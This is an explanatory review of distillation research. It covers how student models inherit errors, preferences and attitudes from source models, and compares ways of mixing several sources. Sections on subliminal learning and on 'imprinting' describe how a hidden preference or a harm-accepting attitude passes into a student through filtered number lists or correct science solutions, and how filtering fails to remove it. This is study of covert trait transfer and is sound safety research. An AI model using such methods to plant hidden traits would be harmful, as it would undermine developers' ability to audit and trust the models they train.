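Suppose a developer uses models A, B and C from three companies, and all three trained partly on answers from a fourth model, D. Each of the four is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. A, B and C each repeat D's answer on a random 60% of questions, chosen separately for each model, and make independent errors on the rest.

Any two of them both repeat D's answer on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of questions. Their errors are identical on those questions and independent on the others, which gives a correlation of 0.36. The effective number of votes is

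3 / (1 + 2 × 0.36) = 1.7

Counting families would suggest three independent votes and a majority that is wrong on 10.4% of questions. To find the actual rate, consider D's mistakes first. When D is wrong, each of the others is wrong with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, and their majority is wrong 76% of the time. When D is right, each is wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the majority is wrong 1.8% of the time. Overall,

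0.2 × 0.76 + 0.8 × 0.018 = 16.6%

The vote is still better than one model, which is wrong 20% of the time, but it achieves only about a third of the expected improvement. All three models are wrong together on 6.3% of questions, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent.

| Sources | Number of families | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated models | 2 | 2.0 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 1.7 |
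| A, B, C and D | 4 | 1.6 |
| A, B, C and an unrelated model | 4 | 2.6 |

Two unrelated models make a better panel than the three related ones. Adding D as a fourth source makes the panel slightly worse, because D's errors have a correlation of 0.6 with those of each other model, and an equal vote gives these correlated errors more weight.

The same problem arises in a dataset that mixes labels from A, B and C but has none from D. If A, B and C repeat D's mistakes on whole types of question, then an average of 68% of the labels will be wrong on the types D gets wrong. A student that learns the most common answer will usually learn D's mistake.

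How much this matters depends on how closely the models follow their ancestor. If A, B and C each repeated D's answer on 30% of questions instead of 60%, their errors would correlate at 0.09, and the three would be worth 2.5 votes. Estimating the independence of models trained on D's output therefore requires knowing how much of D's behavior they kept.

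## What a student model inherits from the model that wrote its data

A student model inherits some kinds of behavior from its source more readily than others. Mistakes in the training text pass on readily because the student is trained to reproduce that text. Preferences and attitudes can also pass on, sometimes through text that seems unrelated to them. Mixing in data from a second source can dilute only the behaviors that the student would have inherited from the first.

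### Errors in the training text

Suppose the correct answer for an input x is f(x), and the source answers f(x) + b(x), where b is its systematic error. A student trained to minimize its average squared distance from the source's answers does best by copying f(x) + b(x). Its average squared error is then the average of b(x)². More examples show the student more precisely what the source would answer, but they carry no information about b. This causes the lasting error that Yamamoto and Wainwright proved. They point out that under common remedies, such as dropping low-confidence answers or combining several sources, the student still imitates the answers it is given.

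In an alternative called residual-as-teacher, the source learns from questions with known answers to predict the student's errors. The student uses these predictions to correct its answers to new questions, and the cycle repeats until the student stops changing.

For example, suppose a source learns to predict every quantity at 80% of its true value, and the correct answer is 100. A student that matches the source will answer 80. With the alternative method, a student that starts at 0 is short by 100. The source estimates this shortfall at 80, so the student moves to 80. The source then estimates the remaining shortfall of 20 at 16, which brings the student to 96, and the next round brings it to 99.2. The source is still just as biased, but the bias applies to a smaller shortfall each round. If the source estimated the shortfall at 0, the student would never improve.

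Yamamoto and Wainwright tested the method on simulated data and image classification. It requires retraining the source model on the student's errors, so a developer who only buys answers from a closed model couldn't use it.

A student can also make its source's errors worse. In *Teacher's pet* (2021), Lukasik and colleagues found that distillation can raise an image classifier's overall accuracy while lowering it for classes with few examples. They traced this drop to the student amplifying the source's errors.

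### Preferences hidden in number sequences

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a source model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it. They instructed the source to love owls, had it continue lists of random-looking numbers, and discarded any response that contained anything other than numbers. They then took a student that started from the same base model as the source and fine-tuned it on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. After training, the student was more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal.

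*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues found it for only four animals (the cat, penguin, panda and phoenix).

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how a student model can pick up a preference for cats from numbers written by another model. Telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a consistent direction. Adding a fixed set of values, called a steering vector, to the model's activity can produce much the same behavior. The vector makes the model more likely to name cats and also slightly changes which numbers it picks. When a student with the same internal structure learns to pick those numbers, it acquires a similar vector, which makes it more likely to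 name cats too.

Several tests support this account. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the source model while it wrote the numbers, students gained almost none of the preference. Undoing a trained student's change along the corresponding vector removed more than half of the effect. The vectors also predicted which preferences would fail to transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't make Qwen name those animals, and students didn't learn to prefer them from numbers.

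The explanation also accounts for why the shared base model matters. Different models represent cats by different internal directions, so the traces that an instruction to love cats leaves in one model's numbers have little effect on another model. In a comparison of Qwen and Ai2's OLMo, each model's own vectors helped it predict the numbers it had written under the matching instruction, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

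The student doesn't always acquire the source's exact preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each source one of 30 preferences of a given type, such as colors, and measured how much each of the 30 strengthened in the student. In 75% of 900 cases, another preference strengthened more than the source's own. For instance, a source that favored emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. A developer who tests a student only for the source's known quirk could miss a related one.

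### The dispute over LoRA

Most experiments on open models used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits how complex a change it can make. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

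The effect also depended on context. A student trained on numbers from a source model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) was the same as in training. With an empty system prompt, the figure was 13%, not much above the untrained model's 9%.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. That rate was too low for the smallest add-ons. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on about 26,000 number lists from a source model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared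 with 3% for a student with all its weights trained.

With 500,000 lists, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. The improvement came from more distinct examples, not more training. Students with high-rank add-ons trained on 10,000 lists 40 times acquired less of the preference than students trained on 25,800 lists twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorize a small number of examples, but that with many examples, adopting the preference that shaped them all is simpler.

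Transfer does not require LoRA, although LoRA greatly reduces the amount of data needed. Two other studies found transfer in students that had all their weights trained. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) observed it in Pythia-160M, a small open model. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on data from a source model that favored cats generated images of cats more often than the original model did.

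Synthetic datasets with half a million examples are not unusual, and OpenThoughts has more than a million. In the number experiments, however, every example came from a model that was strongly instructed to love one animal. A model's ordinary quirks may have a weaker effect on the student.

### How much a shared base model matters

Tang and colleagues tested whether the source and student need the same base model. They trained students on number lists from sources with a favorite animal, and control students on lists from sources without one. They counted how many students in the first group gave the animal a higher probability than any control did.

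| Source and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer occurs between unrelated models, since far more students exceeded every control than chance would produce. But it is much weaker than transfer within one model, and the medians exclude students that showed no clear effect. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability to predict text.

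A shared base model matters less when the student learns from the source's probabilities instead of its text. In another experiment, the student wrote the text and the source supplied its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed from source to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student picked up more of the preference than it did from a source that shared its base model.

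Probabilities can reveal a preference more clearly than text, because a source model may give "bear" a raised probability even where the word doesn't appear. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the comparison, transfer fell sharply, and transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M almost vanished. Much of the transfer between these models therefore came from the animal names.

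Ordinary prose can also carry a preference from one model family to another. According to Feng and colleagues, Draganov and colleagues used source models with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, to answer everyday instructions. They removed every answer that a judge model linked to the preference, but students from other families still picked it up. Later work attributed this to faint traces of meaning that people and models can often spot by reading the data. These traces don't depend on one model's internal structure, so any student that understands the text can learn from them.

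### Imprinting through correct answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, studied a case much closer to normal practice, in which students learn from correct solutions to science questions. They made a harm-accepting and a harm-avoiding version of each of two source models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Mistral AI's Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Both versions trained on the same 22 short scenarios, but with opposite endings. For a change with a two percent chance of injury, the harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, while the harm-accepting version learned to treat the risk as low enough to proceed.

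Tang and Yen measured the difference with ManagerBench, a test in which a model running an operation must choose between its goal and people's safety. In one scenario, faster routes would halve a fleet's delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The harm-avoiding Qwen3 chose safety in 56% of such cases and the harm-accepting one in 25%. The two were almost equally accurate on science questions and almost equally likely to refuse harmful requests, so a developer comparing sources on those measures would have seen little difference.

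Each source then answered science and other technical questions step by step. Tang and Yen kept the 6,943 questions that every source had answered correctly at least once, and took one correct solution per question from each source. None of the resulting datasets contained harmful requests or refusals. Tang and Yen trained three students on these datasets: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral AI's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. The table shows how often each student then chose the safe option on ManagerBench.

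| Source family | Student | Before training | After unmodified source | After harm-accepting source | After harm-avoiding source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3 | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.0% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3 | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |
| Mistral | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 26.6% | 30.8% | 44.3% |
| Mistral | Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 11.3% | 10.4% | 16.4% |
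| Mistral | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 31.0% | 30.3% | 30.7% |

With Qwen3 as the source, the gap between students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting versions was 28 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 23 for Granite and 15 for Ministral, so the attitude transferred to two other model families. With Mistral as the source, the gap was 14 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 6 for Ministral and almost zero for Granite. The attitude transferred more strongly from Mistral to a Qwen model than to Ministral, which has the same developer, so model family is a poor guide to how much will transfer. Tang and Yen did not establish why the Mistral source had a weaker effect.

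Repeating the training with different random seeds changed the size of the gap but not its direction. Among students trained on Qwen3's data, the gap ranged from 19 to 28 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 17 to 23 for Granite.

Students didn't always become more reckless after learning from the harm-accepting source. Granite chose safety slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting Qwen3 than before, but much less often than after learning from the unmodified Qwen3. Even an ordinary source changes a student's attitudes, and the modified versions pushed them further in one direction or the other.

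The inherited behavior was also fairly specific. Students of the harm-avoiding Qwen3 became more cautious about damage to both people and property, but the source model had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. In a separate test with software tools, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite students of the harm-accepting source chose an openly harmful tool somewhat more often than those of the harm-avoiding source. That result is less certain because, for Granite, it depends on how one scores unfinished tasks.

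### Why filtering for correct answers isn't enough

A filter for correctness removes wrong answers but leaves the source's preferences among correct ones unchanged. If a source writes text y in reply to question x with probability p(y | x), then after filtering, every correct text has probability

p(y | x, correct) = p(y | x) / P(correct | x)

Filtering for correctness divides the probability of every correct text by the same number. If a source writes one correct solution three times as often as another, the first will still be three times as common in the filtered data.

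Tang and Yen looked for these preferences by finding the positions in each solution where the other version of the source would have chosen a different token. Only about 2% of positions qualified, mostly ordinary words, punctuation and formatting with no obvious connection to safety. When students didn't learn from those positions during training, the gap fell from 28 to 20 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23 to 10 for Granite. Leaving out an equal number of random positions didn't consistently reduce the gap. Wording choices therefore carry part of the attitude, but a clear gap remained without these positions.

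Having another model rewrite the solutions didn't remove the attitude either. Each of the three student models, before training, rewrote the Qwen3 solutions. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, students trained on solutions from the harm-avoiding source still chose safety more often than those trained on solutions from the harm-accepting one.

The rewriter also had a large influence. Training on the unmodified Qwen3's solutions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate of choosing safety by 15 points when Ministral had rewritten them and raised it by 19 points when Granite had. A developer who uses one model to clean up another's answers is in effect adding a second source.

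Further safety training reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When Tang and Yen trained students to prefer the safer of two responses, the students chose safety more often. But Qwen2.5-7B still chose safety in 39% of cases after learning from the harm-accepting source, compared with 52% after learning from the unmodified one. For Granite, the figures were 66% and 73%.

### What this means for choosing sources

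If a source model's preference shows only in the numbers it chooses, a student from another model family is unlikely to pick up much of it, because the pattern in those numbers depends on the source's internal structure. The risk is greatest when a model learns from its own output or a close relative's, especially from a great many examples. But a source from another family can still pass on any mistake it writes down, as well as attitudes that show in how it explains correct answers. Developers therefore need to test the source's behavior as well as check its data.

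The effect of adding a second source depends on how that source behaves. Tang and Yen tested this by replacing some of the harm-accepting Qwen3's solutions with solutions from the unmodified Qwen3. Each question still had one solution, as in an ordinary mixed dataset. The table shows how often the student models chose safety.

| Share of solutions from the unmodified source | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
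|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| 25% | 39.3% | 35.3% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
| 75% | 49.2% | 46.5% |
| 100% | 45.6% | 44.7% |

Diluting the training data with solutions from the unmodified source worked. When half of the solutions came from that source, Qwen2.5-7B was statistically indistinguishable from a student trained on that source alone. For Granite, this took three quarters. If the attitude simply tracked the source's share of the data, Qwen2.5-7B would have scored 38% with the half-and-half mixture, but its score was well above that. However, there was only one training run per mixture, and changing the random seed alone can move a student's score by several points.

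Both sources in this test were versions of Qwen3-32B, and only one had been trained to accept harm. A source from a different family would have its own tendencies, which might offset or reinforce the first source's. For example, training on the unmodified Mistral's answers left Qwen2.5-7B's rate of choosing safety 9 points lower than before, so adding those answers to the harm-accepting Qwen3's might not have restored the student's caution.

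## Experiments that train on one source or several for a single round

Tang and Yen diluted one source's attitude by adding solutions from another version of the same model. Researchers who mix data from different model families have mostly measured how varied and accurate the student's output is.

The measured benefit of mixing sources depends on what the mix is compared with. Suppose three students, each trained on a different source, score 60, 66 and 72 on a test, and a fourth trained on an even mix of those sources scores 68. The mix is two points better than the average of the single sources and four points worse than the best one, but a developer who compared it only with the weakest would report a gain of eight points.

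### One Llama source against four families

Schaffelder and Gatt tested whether several sources preserve more variety than one. They used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B students on answers to prompts from Dolly. Besides the four small sources described earlier, they used four medium-sized models (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Large and Cohere's Command R+) and four large ones (Llama-3.1-405B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3). In each size group, the Llama model wrote the whole single-source dataset, and each of the four models wrote a quarter of the multi-source one. Control students trained on Dolly's original human answers.

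Each student then answered about 1,500 new prompts, and the untrained Llama model of the same size was used to compute the perplexity of the answers. Perplexity lower than that of the untrained model's own answers suggests that the student's outputs have become less varied.

| Training data | 8B student, small sources | 70B student, small sources | 70B student, medium sources | 70B student, large sources |
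|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Llama only | 1.26 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Four families | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.42 |
| Human answers | 2.68 | 2.41 | 2.41 | 2.41 |

The mix produced higher perplexity than Llama alone in every case, but the effect was small compared with that of human data.

The mix made a bigger difference to how well the students predicted human writing, measured by each student's own perplexity on Dolly's human-written answers to the new prompts (lower is better).

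| Training data | 8B student, small sources | 70B student, small sources | 70B student, medium sources | 70B student, large sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.33 | 5.94 | 5.94 | 5.94 |
| Llama only | 11.04 | 6.88 | 5.86 | 5.71 |
| Four families | 6.88 | 5.11 | 4.42 | 4.86 |
| Human answers | 4.34 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 |

Training on Llama's answers made the 8B student worse at predicting human text. Training on the mix improved it by over a third as much as training on human answers did. For the 70B student, the medium-sized sources gave about two thirds of the improvement that human answers gave. Differences in length and style may explain some of this. Human answers averaged 79 tokens and Llama-3.1-8B's averaged 248. Gemma and Falcon wrote shorter answers than Llama, so the mix was closer to the human data in length.

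The results on vocabulary were less consistent. Schaffelder and Gatt scored variety from 0 to 100 according to how rarely short sequences of words recur. Within individual answers, the 8B student scored 75.1 before training, 73.1 after training on Llama's data alone and 75.5 after training on the mix, so the mix prevented a small loss. But across a sample of 100 answers, it scored slightly lower with the mix than with Llama alone (53.0 against 53.7), and both scores were below the 55.1 it had before training. The 70B student gained variety across answers when it trained on data from the large sources, scoring 61.7 with the mix and 57.2 with Llama alone. None of the training data significantly changed how much the answers varied in meaning.

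Schaffelder and Gatt also tested self-preference, the tendency of a judge model to favor its own writing. The students compared pairs of news summaries written by people and by the source models, and saw each pair in both orders. The bias score is the average preference for Llama's summaries minus the average for the others. For the 8B student, it fell from 0.258 before training to 0.193 with Llama's data, 0.159 with the mix and about zero with human data. For the 70B student, the mix also reduced the bias more than Llama's data alone, but only by 0.007 when the sources were small models. The Llama summaries came from the model before fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned student could favor them less and still favor its own new style.

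Fine-tuning also tended to weaken the students' safety training. Whether one source or several weakened it more depended on the size of the source models.

### More sources or less familiar ones

The single source and the student were always Llama models, and in the 8B case the student learned from its own output. Moving from one source to four therefore also replaced three quarters of the text from the student's own model family with text from other families.

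The 70B student's results help separate the effect of the number of sources from that of their familiarity. Training on Llama-3.1-8B alone raised the student's perplexity to 1.27, about the same as training on the four medium-sized families, so a single source can have this effect if its text is unfamiliar enough. But training on Llama-3.1-8B alone made the student worse at predicting human text, while training on the four families made it better, so unfamiliar text isn't necessarily more humanlike.

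Llama was also the least varied source in every size group. On the same scale for variety within answers, training data from Llama-3.1-8B scored 75.8, compared with 83.0 for Qwen, 84.0 for Falcon, 86.5 for Gemma and 89.2 for humans. Any of the other three models might have been a better single source than Llama, and Gemma alone might have matched the mix. Testing this would require training a student on each source separately.

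Training a student on its own output can also make it less accurate. In *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding*, Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had taught to reason by training it on R1's output, on the best of its own solutions to 817 math problems. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US math competition, fell from 71.6% to 62.9%. Training it instead on solutions from another single source, QwQ-32B, raised its accuracy to 74.2%. If the researchers had compared mixes only with the student's own solutions, almost any mix would have looked good.

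Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment is evidence that mixing sources can reduce output narrowing in one round, at least compared with training a Llama model on Llama output. They didn't test whether the student models gave correct answers or made the same mistakes.

### How much the choice of a single source matters

A mix can easily beat a badly chosen source. To compare three source models, Guha and colleagues had each answer the same kinds of questions, then trained one Qwen2.5-7B student per source on 31,600 of its examples. The table shows the students' average scores on eight tests of math, code and science.

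| Source model | Trained on code questions | Trained on math questions |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 |

The best and worst sources differ by about 14 points. An even mix of the three would take a third of its examples from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which produced much weaker students than the other two. DeepSeek-R1 was the second-best source, despite a 23% lead over QwQ-32B on JEEBench, a test of questions from Indian engineering entrance exams.

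The best source also depends on the skill the developer wants. Among students trained on math questions, QwQ-32B's student scored 71.6 on math tests and DeepSeek-R1's scored 64.8. But DeepSeek-R1's student scored higher on code tests, 14.9 to 10.9.

QwQ-32B may have had an advantage because it comes from the same company as the student. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), training the student, Qwen3-8B, on answers from DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS made it worse. The researchers then had the student write part of each answer, which makes the text more familiar to it. Compared with training on the source's answers alone, this improved results by 3.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.8% for GPT-OSS, but only 1.1% for a larger Qwen3 model. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) recommends choosing a source from the student's own family for multilingual data, and attributes the benefit to a shared architecture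 and tokenizer.

Sometimes the stronger source is much better, because a model learns little from a source that does the task poorly, even if that source's answers are easy to learn from. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) trained a model to write proofs that Rust programs are correct. With 100 attempts per task, the model scored 39% after learning from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15% after learning from the lighter o4-mini.

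### Choosing a source for each prompt

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, compared a random mix of sources with carefully chosen ones. They used 19 source models for general instructions, ranging from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, and 15 for math. Each strategy used the same pool of prompts, 50,000 for general instructions and 10,000 for math.

Their own strategy, PerSyn, sends each prompt to the source whose answer should help the student most. It depends partly on learnability, a measure of how easily the student can learn from an answer. For an answer of n tokens to which the student gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

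learnability = (log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n = −log(perplexity)

An answer with a perplexity of 1.3 has a learnability of −0.26, and one with a perplexity of 4 has a learnability of −1.39. A higher score means the answer is closer to what the student might have written itself.

An answer can be easy to learn from and still be wrong or trivial, so PerSyn also scores quality. For math, quality is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For general instructions, a judge model supplies the score. After putting both measures on a common scale, Zhang and colleagues combine them:

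score = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × learnability

Suppose three sources answer a prompt, with quality scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 and learnability scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0. Their combined scores are 0.64, 0.76 and 0.58. PerSyn would choose the second source, although it is neither the highest in quality nor the easiest to learn from.

Scoring every source's answer to every prompt would be expensive. With 20 sources and 100,000 prompts, a developer would have to generate two million answers and discard 95% of them. Zhang and colleagues instead collected all the sources' answers for only 2,500 prompts and used them to train a router, a small model that predicts from the prompt alone which source will score highest. The router gives each source a number, and the difference between two numbers determines the probability that one source is better than the other:

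P(B is better than A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(o_B − o_A))

Here o_A and o_B are the router's numbers for sources A and B. If they are equal, the probability is 50%, and if B's is higher by 2, it is 88%. The router sends each remaining prompt only to the source with the highest number. Students trained this way did about as well as students trained on the answers that scored highest when every source answered every prompt.

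The table compares PerSyn with four simpler strategies by the students' average scores on six tests. The strongest source was Llama-3.1-405B for general instructions and DeepSeek-R1 for math. The random mix used a randomly chosen source for each prompt. The matched source was a single model, chosen for each student and type of task by weighing the quality of the model's answers against how well they suited the student.

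| Student | Strongest source | Random mix | Strongest in student's family | One matched source | PerSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28.5 | 30.8 | 32.0 | 32.8 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.8 | 47.8 | 48.6 | 49.2 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 28.5 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 31.4 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.4 | 55.4 | 56.6 | 57.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.4 | 31.8 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 |

The random mix did as well as the strongest source or slightly better. This is weak evidence for diversity, because the strongest source, DeepSeek-R1, was a poor choice for such small students. It writes very long solutions, and students trained on them often repeated themselves without reaching an answer. The smallest student gained most from the mix, almost entirely in math. The two students with 3 billion parameters did slightly worse with the mix than with DeepSeek-R1 on all three math tests.

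The single matched source beat the mix on average for all five students, by 1.2 to 2.0 points. Individual differences this small could be due to chance, since one of the tests has only 500 questions, but the matched source scored higher in 28 of the 30 combinations of student and test. It also beat the mix on general instructions for four larger students, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The matched source often came from a different model family than the student. For Llama-3.2-3B, the matched source was a Qwen model for both general instructions and math, and the strongest Llama sources did worse than the random mix. So the advice in *Polyglot Teachers* to match families doesn't hold for every student.

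PerSyn had the highest average for every student, 2.7 to 3.4 points above the random mix. Both strategies draw on several sources and give the student one answer per prompt, so the improvement came from assigning the prompts well. This is the skill selection that Abreu and colleagues describe, in which each source answers more of the questions it is better at. Models with long reasoning were poor sources for most prompts but necessary for a few hard ones. For one student, Zhang and colleagues took the math problems that PerSyn had assigned to these models and gave them to Qwen2.5-Math-7B instead. It solved only 7.4% of them, and the student's average score fell by 1.3%.

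Dropping either the quality measure or the learnability measure made all the students worse, but dropping quality did more harm. Learnability can also favor answers that repeat a student's existing mistakes. If a student already recommends walking to the car wash to get a car washed, an answer that also recommends walking will be easy for it to learn from. In math, a known correct answer protects against this, but for general instructions the protection depends on the judge model not making the same mistake.

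### Mixing sources within one solution

A dataset can also combine several models' work within a single answer. Yun and colleagues did this in a method called CoRD. At each step of a solution, every source proposes the next step. Another model, usually QwQ-32B, then estimates how likely the correct final answer is given the reasoning so far. For a correct answer of M tokens,

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M)^(1/M)

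where the p's are the probabilities that the scoring model gives to those tokens. If adding one source's step gives a two-token answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.6. If another source's step gives 0.8 and 0.8, the score is 0.8, so that step is the better continuation. CoRD keeps the four best partial solutions at each step, because a line of reasoning that looks weak at first may turn out well. The method needs questions with known answers.

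Yun and colleagues compared this with choosing the best complete solution by the same score. They ran both methods with QwQ-32B alone, sampled at three temperatures, and with a mix of QwQ-32B, R1-Qwen-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The table shows the students' accuracy, averaged over the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions.

| Training data | 7B student | 14B student | 32B student | Llama 8B student |
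|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 59.4% | 62.7% | 39.2% |
| Complete solutions, one source | 48.0% | 63.6% | 68.5% | 41.1% |
| Complete solutions, three sources | 49.4% | 61.4% | 68.6% | 36.1% |
| Built step by step, one source | 50.7% | 66.5% | 70.1% | 44.1% |
| Built step by step, three sources | 53.2% | 68.6% | 74.9% | 46.9% |

When the researchers selected complete solutions, using three sources instead of one helped one student slightly, made almost no difference to another and hurt two. When the sources built solutions together step by step, all four students scored 2 to 5 points higher with three sources than with one, though the Llama student's gain assumes that a mislabeled row in the published results is the three-source one. The two competitions together have only 60 questions, so one question is worth 1.7 points. The step-by-step gains are more convincing because they appear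 for every student.

Yun and colleagues also trained the 32B student on each source separately, which allows a comparison with both the average source and the best one.

| Method | R1-Qwen-32B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | QwQ-32B | Average of the three | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions | 55.4% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 63.3% | 68.6% |
| Built step by step | 62.9% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |

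Selecting among three models' complete solutions was about as good as using the best model alone, and 5 points better than the average. This could help a developer who doesn't know which source is best. Only building solutions step by step clearly beat the best source, and it did so by using the models for different parts of a solution. R1-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B supplied most of the early steps, which set up the problem, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus supplied more of the conclusions.

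More correct data didn't always produce better students. With more sources, 85% of the selected complete solutions had the right answer, up from 77%, but the students barely benefited. In another comparison, GPT5-mini merged the three sources' solutions into one. The merged solutions were correct 91% of the time, but the 32B student's accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 71.6% to 12.7%. These solutions were much shorter, and students trained on them stopped reasoning at length.

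Mixing complete solutions did help the 32B student on other kinds of questions. With three sources instead of one, its accuracy rose from 80.5% to 88.2% on questions about financial tables and from 86.1% to 88.4% on biomedical questions. Building solutions step by step was again better, at 95.2% and 91.8%.

Extra computation doesn't seem to explain CoRD's advantage. When Yun and colleagues doubled the number of complete solutions to choose from, the process took longer than CoRD but raised the 32B student's average accuracy by less than a point. The choice of scoring model mattered more. When R1-Qwen-32B scored the steps instead of QwQ-32B, the student's average fell to 60.9%, below its accuracy before training. So although three models write the solutions, CoRD's success depends heavily on the one model that scores the steps.

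### Weighting every source's answer

Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, present a method called COMPACT, which keeps all the sources' answers but gives some of them more influence. Four sources answer each question, and the student minimizes a weighted sum of its errors in predicting their answers:

total loss = α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + α₃L₃ + α₄L₄

L₁ to L₄ measure how badly the student predicts each answer, with an added term that rewards it for reaching the same final answer from different solutions. The weights α sum to 1 and vary by question. A source gets more weight if its reasoning makes the student more confident in the correct answer, if its answer resembles the other sources' answers, and if the student can easily predict its answer. For example, if the sources' combined scores are 1, 0, 0 and −1, the usual formula for turning scores into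 weights gives them 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%.

Cui and colleagues tested the parts of COMPACT on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Weighting all sources equally improved on the untrained student, but the results were worse and less stable than COMPACT's. When they ignored whether the reasoning helped the student reach the correct answer, nearly all the weight went to the two general-purpose sources, whose answers were easier to predict, instead of the two reasoning models. The student's scores on subjects other than math then fell by 9.7% on average. This agrees with PerSyn's results, in which learnability was useful only alongside a measure of quality.

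Favoring answers that resemble each other also improved results, by about 5%. This method can suppress a mistake that only one source makes, but it would reinforce a mistake that most sources share.

COMPACT raised the 1.5B student's score on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, from 50.4% to 56.2%, while a single-source method left it at 49.8%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because Cui and colleagues ran each competing method with its original settings. Another multi-source method, in which the sources review each other's work, reached 58.1%.

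### Matching prompts, length and quality

A fair test of mixing would give each student the same prompts, the same amount of text and answers of equal quality. None of the three experiments in the table does all of this.

| Experiment | Prompts | Length of answers | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaffelder and Gatt, small sources | Same | About 14% shorter in the mix | Not matched |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same pool | Not reported | Not reported |
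| Yun and colleagues, complete solutions | Same | Same upper limit | 77% correct with one source, 85% with three |

In *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning*, whether mixing sources helped depends on the baseline. A Llama-3.1-8B student trained on reasoning from several sources averaged 42.0% on seven text-based tests, while one trained on a single source's reasoning averaged 41.8%. The paper reports the mix as slightly worse than no mixing, for which it lists 42.8%, but that figure is identical to the one for a student trained without any written-out reasoning. Neither difference is large enough to favor one source or several.

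In the same study, mixing sources produced small gains on some visual tasks, such as an increase from 59.9% to 61.7% on image questions that require outside knowledge. The mix did slightly worse than a single source on a test of website use.

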